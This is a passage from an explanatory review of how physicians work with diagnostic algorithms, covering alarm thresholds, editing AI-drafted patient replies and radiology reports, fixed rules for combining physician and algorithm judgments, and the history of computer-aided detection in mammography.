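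Participants usually turned the sensitivity up because they would rather reject false alarms than miss a dividing cell, but this can add a lot of false alarms. In a technical test at the usual threshold, the algorithm found 65% of dividing cells, and 70% of its flags were correct. When Gu, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to find 85%, only 22% of the flags were correct. For every 100 dividing cells, the algorithm would find 20 more, but false alarms would rise from about 27 to about 308. A pathologist can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but she may check each flag less carefully after the first hundred.

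### Questioning predictions and correcting the model itself

Newer systems let physicians examine an algorithm's predictions in more detail. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The clinicians followed how a patient's predicted risk had changed over time and compared the factors behind it with their own understanding of the case. Total time on the tasks did not differ significantly, though senior clinicians took slightly longer. Examining a prediction this way may reveal a mistake, but the physician must still decide what the prediction should have been.

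With language models, a physician could ask for more than a list of factors. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) proposes an untested design that would let physicians select one step in a model's diagnostic reasoning and ask for evidence or an alternative. This could help a physician who has noticed a doubtful step, but the model might also produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, or change a right answer because she questioned it. A test of the design would have to count both kinds of error.

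Physicians can also correct what a model has learned. *MEDebiaser* (2025) describes a system in which they mark the areas of an image that a model should or shouldn't use, and the model learns from these corrections during training. In the earlier example of the harmless mole, a doctor could mark the pen line as irrelevant. Cropping the photograph would help only that patient, but if the correction worked, the model would stop associating pen marks with melanoma in later patients too.

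A permanent correction can also do more damage, because a mistake made during training could affect every later patient, while a pathologist who moves a SMILY slider too far spoils only one search. *MEDebiaser* warns that too much correction can make a model fit its training images too closely, even when its explanations look satisfactory to physicians. It therefore recommends that physicians and engineers check the corrected model together.

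## What happens when the physician edits a draft written by the algorithm?

A physician can change anything in a draft, but she has to notice what needs changing. Draft reports have saved radiologists time with no measured rise in errors, while draft replies to patients have saved little time. In one simulated clinic, physicians' edits worsened an algorithm's diagnoses more often than they improved them.

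Suppose the man with the cough, who also takes a blood thinner, writes to his family doctor through the hospital's website. He has been coughing up a little blood since yesterday and asks whether this can wait until his appointment in three weeks. A language model drafts a reply that thanks him for his message, explains that a long-lasting cough can irritate the airways, confirms the date of his appointment and recommends plenty of fluids. Every sentence is true, but the draft doesn't tell him that he needs to see a doctor today.

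A label such as "nodule" is a single claim that the physician can compare with the image. A chest report may contain 20 claims. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of reports (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one error. The physician has to check all 20 claims to find any errors, and in most reports she will find none.

Drafts written by algorithms seem to omit relevant information more often than they invent facts, and an omission leaves the physician no sentence to check. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, who examined 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two contained invented facts and 25 left out relevant information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also identifies missing information as the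 main problem with AI summaries of patients' records, and warns that it is harder to detect than invented facts.

Fluent wording gives the physician little reason to stop and check, and sending the draft unchanged takes one click. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce such tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit. People also remember text they produced themselves better than text they only read, so a doctor who approves a draft may remember less about the patient.

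Still, checking a draft can remove many errors. According to the review *For the record*, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

### Replies to patients

Clinicians don't use most of the replies that language models draft for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some of which followed clinicians using GPT-4 drafts in live record systems. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one study, 17.5% in another and 20% in a third.

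In the second of these, by Afshar and colleagues, the share rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, when nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians sent only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing, but they never used most drafts. Of the drafts they did use, roughly 7% to 15% went out almost as written, depending on which period the 2.6% refers to.

Clinicians may well have discarded the worst drafts, which is also a form of review. The usage figures don't show how many errors remained in the replies they sent. In another study in the review, by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. The drafts contained more education and less direct action than physicians' own replies, much like the draft for the man with the cough.

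When physicians worked from these drafts, their replies became longer and more alike. This could mean that the drafts reminded them of useful information, or that they adopted the model's assessment of what the patient needed. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, also included in the review, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

The time savings are small or absent. When drafts were available, physicians in that study spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and wrote longer replies. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, though clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at New York University, though reviewing and editing might offset it. *A scoping review of studies on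 secure messaging through patient portals*, covering 35 studies of drafted replies, found inconsistent savings and an almost universal need for edits.

In an automated test on real primary care messages, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimated that the best models would cut clinicians' edits by only 25% to 26%. It also found that clinicians differed widely in what they wanted from a draft, and it recommends adapting the models to each clinician.

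Physicians can also tell the model what to change instead of editing the draft themselves. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with writing from scratch. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing the draft, but it introduced errors. One likely reason is that the model rewrites the text after each instruction, so the physician has a new draft to check when she thinks she has finished.

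Much of the ophthalmologists' editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations. These changes are useful, but they don't show that the physician checked the medical content, and a heavily edited reply can still contain the model's original mistake.

### Draft imaging reports

Radiologists have more to gain from drafts because every image needs a report, often with many routine sentences. Three studies tested drafts in different ways. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in them. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists who used drafts in routine care. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had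 radiologists accept or reject findings one at a time. Times are means for Huang and colleagues and medians for the others:

| Study | Reports written with the algorithm | Time without | Time with | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 30 chest CT reports | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 0.27 significant errors per report, compared with 0.38 without drafts |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,980 X-ray reports | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | No difference found by reviewing radiologists |
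| Sridharan and colleagues | 1,054 chest X-ray reports | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | Not measured |

Acosta and colleagues used GPT-4 to write draft reports from the original reports of 20 scans and to insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. One radiologist and two trainees each reported all 20 scans, using drafts for half of them. The reports written with drafts contained about 8 clinically significant errors, compared with 11 in those written without. If about 15 of the 30 drafts they used contained planted errors, the readers must have corrected many of these errors, unless a lot of them were too minor to count as clinically significant.

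With so few errors, the comparison is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, these counts are consistent with anything from a 70% drop in the error rate to a 75% rise. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that makes radiology software.

The drafts followed a standard template that lists normal findings, so if the software missed fluid around the lungs, the draft could falsely state "No pleural effusion." This gives the radiologist something to check, unlike the reply to the man with the cough. But the software highlighted only abnormal findings, correct or not, which probably drew readers' attention to false alarms and away from findings falsely listed as normal.

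Huang and colleagues studied a model that drafted reports for all kinds of X-rays at a group of 12 hospitals. Radiologists using the model took 29 seconds less per report than they had before, with a margin of error of about 21 seconds either way. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change in speed, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the difference, but the study wasn't randomised.

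Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists had also added later corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 without. This second comparison is weaker because it misses errors that no one noticed.

For every 100 words in a draft, the radiologists typically changed, added or deleted 31 in chest reports and 63 in others. The model may therefore have saved time mainly by supplying a starting point. Drafts may also sometimes help radiologists notice more findings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which draft reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author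 worked for the model's developer.

In the study by Sridharan and colleagues, at a hospital in Singapore, the software showed each finding with a probability and a heat map. The radiologist accepted or rejected each finding and could add others, and the accepted findings went into the report. Eight radiologists first reported the X-rays without the software and then, after a four-week break, reported the same ones with it. Some of the time saved may be because the radiologists had seen the images before, or because different computer systems recorded the times.

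Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings from 46.7% of the reports but added one to only 3.1%. The software may have flagged too much and missed very little, or radiologists may have checked the listed findings carefully and searched less for others, as some users of xPath did when grading brain tumours. The study measured only time, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

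Radiologists finished X-rays that the software had classified as normal in a median of 12 seconds. This doesn't prove carelessness, because in another study from the systematic review, radiologists averaged about 13 seconds on such X-rays even without an algorithm.

A radiologist can't assume that a good draft is complete. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of radiologists' own. They noted missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of the AI reports and 17.8% of their assessments of the radiologists' reports. A radiologist who edits only the wording of such a draft will miss about as much as if she had signed a colleague's report without reading it.

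### When the algorithm takes the history

An algorithm can also question the patient and draft the diagnosis and plan, so the physician reviews the case without having questioned the patient herself. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with AMIE, a conversational system from Google. This version questions patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or personal advice. A second program checks every message for such content before the patient sees it.

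AMIE then writes a note in four parts: the patient's account, the measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the full conversation on the left of her screen, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases, and 20 experienced primary care physicians reviewed the results as if they were responsible for the outcome. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians judged only half of the decisions appropriate. They thought the reviewing physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information to send one in 6.7%.

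The edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When early-career physicians, rather than AMIE, had taken the history, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60 cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could partly explain this, since a very good draft has more room to get worse. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, which also made the break-even condition for review hard to meet.

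But the ratings may understate the value of the edits. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, or added advice about when to seek urgent care. They also consistently corrected made-up or incorrect details. Physicians can reasonably disagree about such changes, and the reviewers had no special training for the task.

A physician can catch some of the note's omissions by reading the conversation beside it. In one case, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen that the patient had mentioned, and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The conversation doesn't contain answers to questions AMIE never asked, however, and AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for the cases. A good physician wouldn't ask about all of them either, but she could go back to the patient. Several reviewers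 wanted to do this and found the interface too restrictive.

Review took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation. That figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study, so the real saving is uncertain.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and this time it told them about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live. No supervisor had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they clarified or corrected something three times. In one case, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future.

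The clinicians who then saw the patients were supposed to receive the conversation and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to review either, partly because staff had to transfer the files and email them. The appointments went ahead anyway, but if a clinician's review had been the only safeguard, it would have failed in those cases because no review took place.

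AMIE's list contained the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 55. Independent physicians rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Most of the clinicians had probably seen AMIE's list, so these ratings don't compare AMIE with unaided clinicians. They don't test editing either, because AMIE's plan was hidden from the clinicians, who examined the patients themselves.

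### Designs that could make checking easier

Linking each sentence to its source would let a physician check a claim without searching the whole record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* suggests giving physicians access to the source data for this purpose. Vedadi and colleagues showed reviewers the conversation beside the note but didn't test how well they would have done without it.

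Links would not help the man who is coughing up blood, because every sentence in the draft reply to him is true. The software would instead have to highlight anything in his message that the draft doesn't address. This might catch the missing advice, but the idea still needs to be tested.

Marking uncertain sentences has a similar limit, since software can't mark a sentence that is missing from the draft. A physician may also read unmarked text less carefully. Sridharan and colleagues displayed a probability for each finding, but only as part of a larger package, and they didn't measure its effect on errors.

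Their system also comes closest to requiring confirmation, because radiologists had to work through the findings before completing a report. For patient messages, a hospital could require confirmation only for a few dangerous matters, such as drug doses and urgent symptoms. The software might block a reply until the doctor answers "Does this patient need to be seen today?" That question would appear even if the draft didn't mention the blood. But if it appeared with every request for a repeat prescription, doctors would soon answer it without thinking.

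The doctor could also write a few words of her own before the draft appears, such as "blood, on blood thinner, see today". Comparing the draft with her note would make it easier to notice if the draft didn't mention an urgent visit. AHRQ's point about memory is another reason to try this, but the studies of drafts described here didn't test it. Everett and colleagues had physicians answer first when making diagnoses and planning next steps, not when editing a draft. A note that takes ten seconds to write would also use up half of the 20 seconds that a drafted reply saved at New York University.

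## Do fixed rules for combining the two judgments work better than review?

Fixed rules have outperformed both physicians and algorithms in several studies, but researchers have rarely compared them with review on the same patients. The main advantage of fixed rules is that a physician who never sees the algorithm's output can't over-rely on it or dismiss it, but this also means nobody checks whether the output makes sense for the patient.

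### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest rule for two probabilities is a weighted average, where w is the physician's share of the weight:

**combined probability = w × physician's probability + (1 − w) × algorithm's probability**

For the man with the cough, the radiologist's 20% and the algorithm's 70% average to 45% with equal weights. A hospital can also average the logarithms of the odds:

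**log(combined odds) = w × log(physician's odds) + (1 − w) × log(algorithm's odds)**

The radiologist's odds are 0.25 and the algorithm's are 2.33. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(0.25 × 2.33) = 0.76, a probability of 43%. The two formulas differ more when one estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the radiologist estimates 1% and the algorithm outputs 50%, averaging probabilities gives about 26% and averaging log-odds gives about 9%.

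Both averages fall between the two estimates, which can be too cautious. Suppose 10% of such patients have a tumour. The radiologist's 20% and the algorithm's 70% are both above 10%, so each estimate is evidence for a tumour. If their evidence is independent, the likelihood ratios are 2.25 and 21, and the combined odds are 1/9 × 2.25 × 21 = 5.25, or a probability of 84%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the right answer is much lower. Choosing a formula therefore means assuming how much evidence the two estimates share.

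Averaging also makes sense only if both probabilities are on the same scale. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) tested CheXMax, an algorithm that counts any probability above about 4% as pneumonia, on chest X-rays. If CheXMax returned 5% and a radiologist said 60%, both would have flagged the X-ray. But the average is 32.5%, which would clear the patient if the hospital's threshold were 50%.

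### "Either flags" and "both flag"

Suppose a physician has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and an algorithm has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They judge separately, and their errors are independent given disease status, so the algorithm is no more likely to miss a tumour the physician missed than any other tumour.

Under "either flags", the hospital misses a tumour only when both miss it, and clears a healthy person only when both clear her:

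sensitivity = 1 − (0.20 × 0.15) = 97%

specificity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

Under "both flag", the reverse applies:

sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

specificity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 99%

Among 10,000 people of whom 1% have a tumour, the results would be:

| | Tumours found (of 100) | Tumours missed | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80 | 20 | 990 |
| Algorithm alone | 85 | 15 | 990 |
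| Either flags | 97 | 3 | 1,881 |
| Both flag | 68 | 32 | 99 |

Compared with the algorithm alone, the "either flags" rule finds 12 more tumours but raises 891 more false alarms, about 74 for each extra tumour. The "both flag" rule raises 891 fewer false alarms but misses 17 more tumours. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them, because a hospital that flagged nobody would be right about roughly 9,900 people, compared with 9,869 under "both flag" and about 8,116 under "either flags".

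The hospital could also find more tumours by lowering the algorithm's threshold, without asking the physician. If the algorithm's scores for healthy and diseased people follow two bell curves of equal width, the algorithm alone would find 92 or 93 tumours, with 1,881 false alarms. Accepting more false alarms therefore accounts for 7 or 8 of the 12 extra tumours, and the second opinion accounts for only 4 or 5.

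### How shared errors shrink the gain

In practice, some tumours are hard for everyone to see. Let s be the share of diseased patients whom both miss, beyond the 3% that independence predicts. Then

sensitivity of "either flags" = 97% − s

sensitivity of "both flag" = 68% + s

Suppose the physician and the algorithm both miss the same 12 of the 100 tumours instead of 3, so s is 9 percentage points. Both also mistake old scars for tumours, so they share 500 false alarms instead of 99. The "either flags" rule now finds 88 tumours and raises 1,480 false alarms. That is only 3 more tumours than the algorithm finds alone, with about 163 additional false alarms for each extra tumour.

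Under the same bell curves, the algorithm alone could find 90 tumours with 1,480 false alarms, so the hospital would do better to lower the threshold than to add the physician's opinion in this way. The "both flag" rule now finds 77 tumours instead of 68, but it eliminates only about half of the algorithm's false alarms instead of nine-tenths.

Whether a combination rule is worthwhile depends on how often the physician and the algorithm make the same mistake. A hospital needs both judgments for the same patients to measure this, because it can't be worked out from their separate sensitivities and specificities.

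### Pooling lists of diagnoses

Shared errors may be less of a problem when there are many possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will often give different wrong answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to combine physicians' diagnoses with those of large language models. It extended a method from *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023), which had pooled ten people's diagnoses for each of 1,333 cases.

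Each physician or model submits a ranked list of diagnoses. Software matches different names for the same disease and then gives every diagnosis a score:

**score = sum over all lists of (weight of the source ÷ rank on its list)**

Suppose a physician ranks tuberculosis first, one model ranks pneumonia first, another ranks lung abscess first, and all three rank lung cancer second. With equal weights, lung cancer scores ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 and each of the others scores 1, so the combined list puts lung cancer first even though it was second on all three original lists.

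The weights depend on past performance. In a group of three, a source gains two-thirds of a point if it alone gets a case right, one-third if it and one other are right, and nothing if all three are right. Most physicians had solved too few cases to have individual weights, so those physicians shared one.

Zöller and colleagues applied the rule to 2,133 written cases from an online platform, using 40,762 lists from physicians and answers from five language models. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so the two sets of judgments were independent. The researchers set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest, repeating this with different splits. The test cases came from the same platform as the cases used to set the weights.

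Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had included it in about a third of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, their first choices were less likely than usual to match. The models' answers matched one another more than they matched physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong.

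Pooling the answers of several models can also help without a physician. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), the combined list from three models had the right diagnosis in its top five in 75.3% of cases, compared with an average of 59.0% for single models. But the average model is easier to outperform than the best one. Zöller and colleagues found that pooling their five models ranked the correct diagnosis first about as often as the best model did alone.

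Physicians may have less to contribute now, because they added least to the best of the five models, and newer models have since surpassed all five. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in practice, because the platform's editors may have left out the common, straightforward cases that physicians usually see.

The study did not test how physicians would use the pooled list. In a clinic, a physician would probably receive it as advice and decide what to do with it, so the process would again involve review. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing whether seeing the list improves physicians' final diagnoses.

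### Letting the algorithm decide only when it is confident

Pooling requires a physician to judge every case, so it saves no work. A hospital can instead set two thresholds for the algorithm's score. The algorithm clears images that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A physician judges the remaining images without seeing their scores.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this rule with mammograms from the German screening programme. They chose the thresholds using data from six screening sites and then tested them on 82,851 mammograms from two others. The table shows the results at the new sites for the main pair of thresholds and two alternatives:

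| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms the algorithm correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Algorithm alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Thresholds set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Thresholds set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

With the main thresholds, the rule improved both sensitivity and specificity, which neither "either flags" nor "both flag" can do. In a population of 10,000 with 100 cancers, it would find 2 or 3 more cancers than one radiologist and raise about 99 fewer false alarms. Both could improve because the algorithm, though worse than the radiologists overall, was better on the mammograms where its confidence was high.

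The radiologists' judgments were independent of the algorithm because they came from the original readings, which were made without it. Two radiologists read each mammogram in this programme, and the study counted only cancers that at least one of them had found. It left out cancers that both missed and that came to light between screening rounds. A sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means 87.2% of the cancers that the two radiologists found between them. Vara funded the study, employed several of the researchers and helped to analyse the data.

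Leibig and colleagues also assumed that nobody would correct the algorithm's confident decisions. But they planned to show the radiologist a prefilled normal report for each cleared mammogram, and a warning if she dismissed one that the algorithm had confidently flagged. She would then be reviewing the algorithm's output again, which can lead to errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* later examined AI in routine screening, where radiologists' reactions affect the results.

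Patel and colleagues tested a similar rule on 50 chest X-rays, 20 of which showed pneumonia. Thirteen radiologists worked in two groups without seeing the output of the algorithm, CheXMax. They first judged each X-ray alone. Each group then chose a probability of pneumonia together, with each member using a virtual magnet to pull a marker across a shared screen. The rule used CheXMax's judgment for the 30 X-rays on which its confidence was highest and the groups' judgments for the other 20.

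Individual radiologists were right 76% of the time, CheXMax 82% and the groups 84%. The combination was right 91% of the time (the paper also gives 92%). Each group judged all 50 X-rays, so there were 100 group decisions to compare with the algorithm's. They disagreed with CheXMax on 24, and each side was right 12 times. Its confidence made the difference:

| | Disagreements | Groups right | CheXMax right |
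|---|---|---|---|
| CheXMax unsure | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| CheXMax confident | 13 | 2 | 11 |

Peng and colleagues proved that no rule based on confidence can be safe in every setting, but this one worked well in Patel and colleagues' study. The evidence is thin, because they chose the range of uncertain scores and measured its success on the same 50 X-rays. Other ranges also worked, as long as the groups received roughly 6% to 32% of the cases, but these were tested on the same X-rays too.

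The comparison also gives the radiologists an unusual advantage, because few hospitals would gather six or seven of them to look for pneumonia. A single radiologist might have resolved fewer of the uncertain cases. Four of the researchers were affiliated with Unanimous AI, the company behind the group software. The groups never saw CheXMax's results while they deliberated, so the study can't show whether the rule works better than review.

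### Choosing a mode for each X-ray

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) included review in its comparison. It reanalysed readings by 159 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A model assigned each X-ray to the algorithm, an unaided radiologist or an assisted one, so the handover rule was learned rather than fixed.

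Gao and colleagues trained the model on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65 others. Its score was 1 minus the distance between the final probability and the reference standard, minus a penalty whenever a radiologist took part. With a penalty of 0.02, for example, a radiologist had to bring the probability at least 2 percentage points closer to the reference standard for involving one to improve the score.

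The baseline was the single mode that scored best on the training X-rays, applied to every case. With no penalty for radiologists' time, that mode was the assisted radiologist, and the model's case-by-case choices raised the average score by 0.025. The gain was 0.028 with a penalty of 0.02 and 0.010 with a penalty of 0.05. At penalties of 0.10 and above, the model always chose the algorithm, so there was no gain.

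The best single mode had to cover two different findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart's outline or the space between the lungs. A hospital could instead fix one mode for each finding. The scores that Gao and colleagues report make it possible to check how well this would have worked:

| Cost of a radiologist | Airspace opacity: learned choice | Airspace opacity: always an assisted radiologist | Heart and central chest: learned choice | Heart and central chest: always the algorithm |
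|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| 0.05 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

For the heart and central chest, always using the algorithm did as well as having a trained model choose case by case. For airspace opacity, choosing case by case helped when the cost assigned to using a radiologist was low, but not when it was 0.05. Much of the reported gain therefore seems to come from treating the two findings differently, which a fixed rule can also do. This comparison favors the fixed rule because it uses the test results to pick the modes, and with 65 X-rays, such small differences are uncertain. Still, the simple rule would be worth trying before building a model to choose for each patient.

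### Should physicians and algorithms have separate roles?

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued that radiologists and algorithms should have separate responsibilities. Rajpurkar had co-authored the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues and the study by Patel and colleagues. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, Rajpurkar believes radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves.

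The editorial describes three models. In the first, the algorithm does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image and the algorithm drafts the report. In the third, the algorithm handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer the third.

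The first two models divide the work, but the radiologist still has to review the summary or the draft. Only the third takes some cases away from physicians altogether. The simulation by Leibig and colleagues is the most direct evidence for this model, but it covered a single task, and no radiologist worked under the rule.

Mammography screening may also be unusually well suited to it. The women have no symptoms, so the image contains much of what a radiologist needs. But if the man with the cough is bringing up blood, a radiologist who knows this may want a CT scan even if his X-ray looks normal, whereas an algorithm given only the image would clear him. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate. A hospital could send every patient with a worrying symptom to a radiologist, but only if someone has recorded the symptom where the software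 can find it.

It is unclear who should answer for cancers that a fixed rule misses and a radiologist would have caught. Leibig and colleagues set their lower threshold so that about 3% of cancers in the validation data fell below it. If nobody reads the mammograms the rule clears, cancers like these will be missed. The rule may still find more cancers overall, but a radiologist would probably have caught some of the ones it misses. The EU's AI Act expects people to be able to override an algorithm's output, but they are unlikely to do so for images they never open.

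Rajpurkar and Topol propose pilot programmes with openly shared results, and a clinical certification for AI systems, perhaps from independent bodies. Before a hospital uses a system, this could establish how often it errs, but not who is liable for its errors. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* identifies him as a co-founder of the company a2z Radiology AI.

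A threshold that is safe for one group of patients may be unsafe for another. Suppose an algorithm clears 63% of healthy people and 3% of people with a tumour. Among 10,000 people screened, 100 of whom have a tumour, it clears 6,240, and 3 of those cleared (1 in 2,080) have a tumour. In a clinic where 10% of patients have a tumour, it clears 5,700 out of 10,000, and 30 of those cleared (1 in 190) have a tumour. The algorithm's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but a cleared patient in the clinic is about 11 times as likely to have a tumour.

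Sorting also changes the mix of cases radiologists see. If the algorithm removes only normal images, disease becomes more common among the rest, and radiologists may start to flag more of them. Leibig and colleagues avoided much of this change by also removing mammograms the algorithm confidently classified as positive, which left cancer about as common among the referred mammograms as in the full set. But the radiologists in their data had read the full mix, so the study couldn't test how they would read only the third the algorithm was uncertain about.

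All these rules also depend on physicians judging without the algorithm's output. If a radiologist sees the algorithm's mark before recording her opinion, her errors become more like the algorithm's, and the "either flags" rule loses some of its benefit. She may also read less carefully once she knows that the algorithm's flag will trigger a scan whatever she says. The studies could not detect this, because the physicians were not working under the rules. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, finds that most research still tests algorithms apart from radiologists' workflow.

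A hospital that adopts such a rule would need to keep collecting physicians' unaided judgments, including for patients the algorithm clears, to check whether the rule still works. In the screening example, radiologists would have to examine about 2,000 cleared images to encounter one tumour the algorithm missed, and they might well overlook it.

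## What happens in routine care, and after months or years of use?

An algorithm that helps physicians in an experiment can fail in routine care, as the first widely used software for breast screening did. Newer software has helped screening programmes find more cancers without many more false alarms. Physicians also change how they use an algorithm as they gain experience with it, so a trial lasting a few weeks may not show what happens two years later.

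### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, reports that radiologists generally used it for second reading. Use of the software with US digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

Some early reader studies had been encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been read as normal at screening. Thirty-one came from women with an interval cancer, one found between screening rounds. The software raised the radiologists' sensitivity for these cancers from 32% to 42%, but it also raised the share of healthy women they would have recalled for more tests from 17% to 24%.

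The radiologists recalled about two more healthy women for each additional cancer they found. That ratio was low because about a quarter of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with perhaps 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If radiologists reacted the same way there, they would recall about 140 more healthy women for each additional cancer. The software had also marked something on 73 of the 89 mammograms from healthy women, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

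In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a comparison of 429,345 mammograms from routine care at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the change, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without breast cancer. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that recalls increased by 32%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies increased by 19.7% but the cancer detection rate did not change.

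These facilities added the software to their existing way of reading mammograms, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating its effect on radiologists. It wasn't randomised, though, and other things may have changed at the same time. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, included 25 centres that had used the software for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, or the software may have improved.

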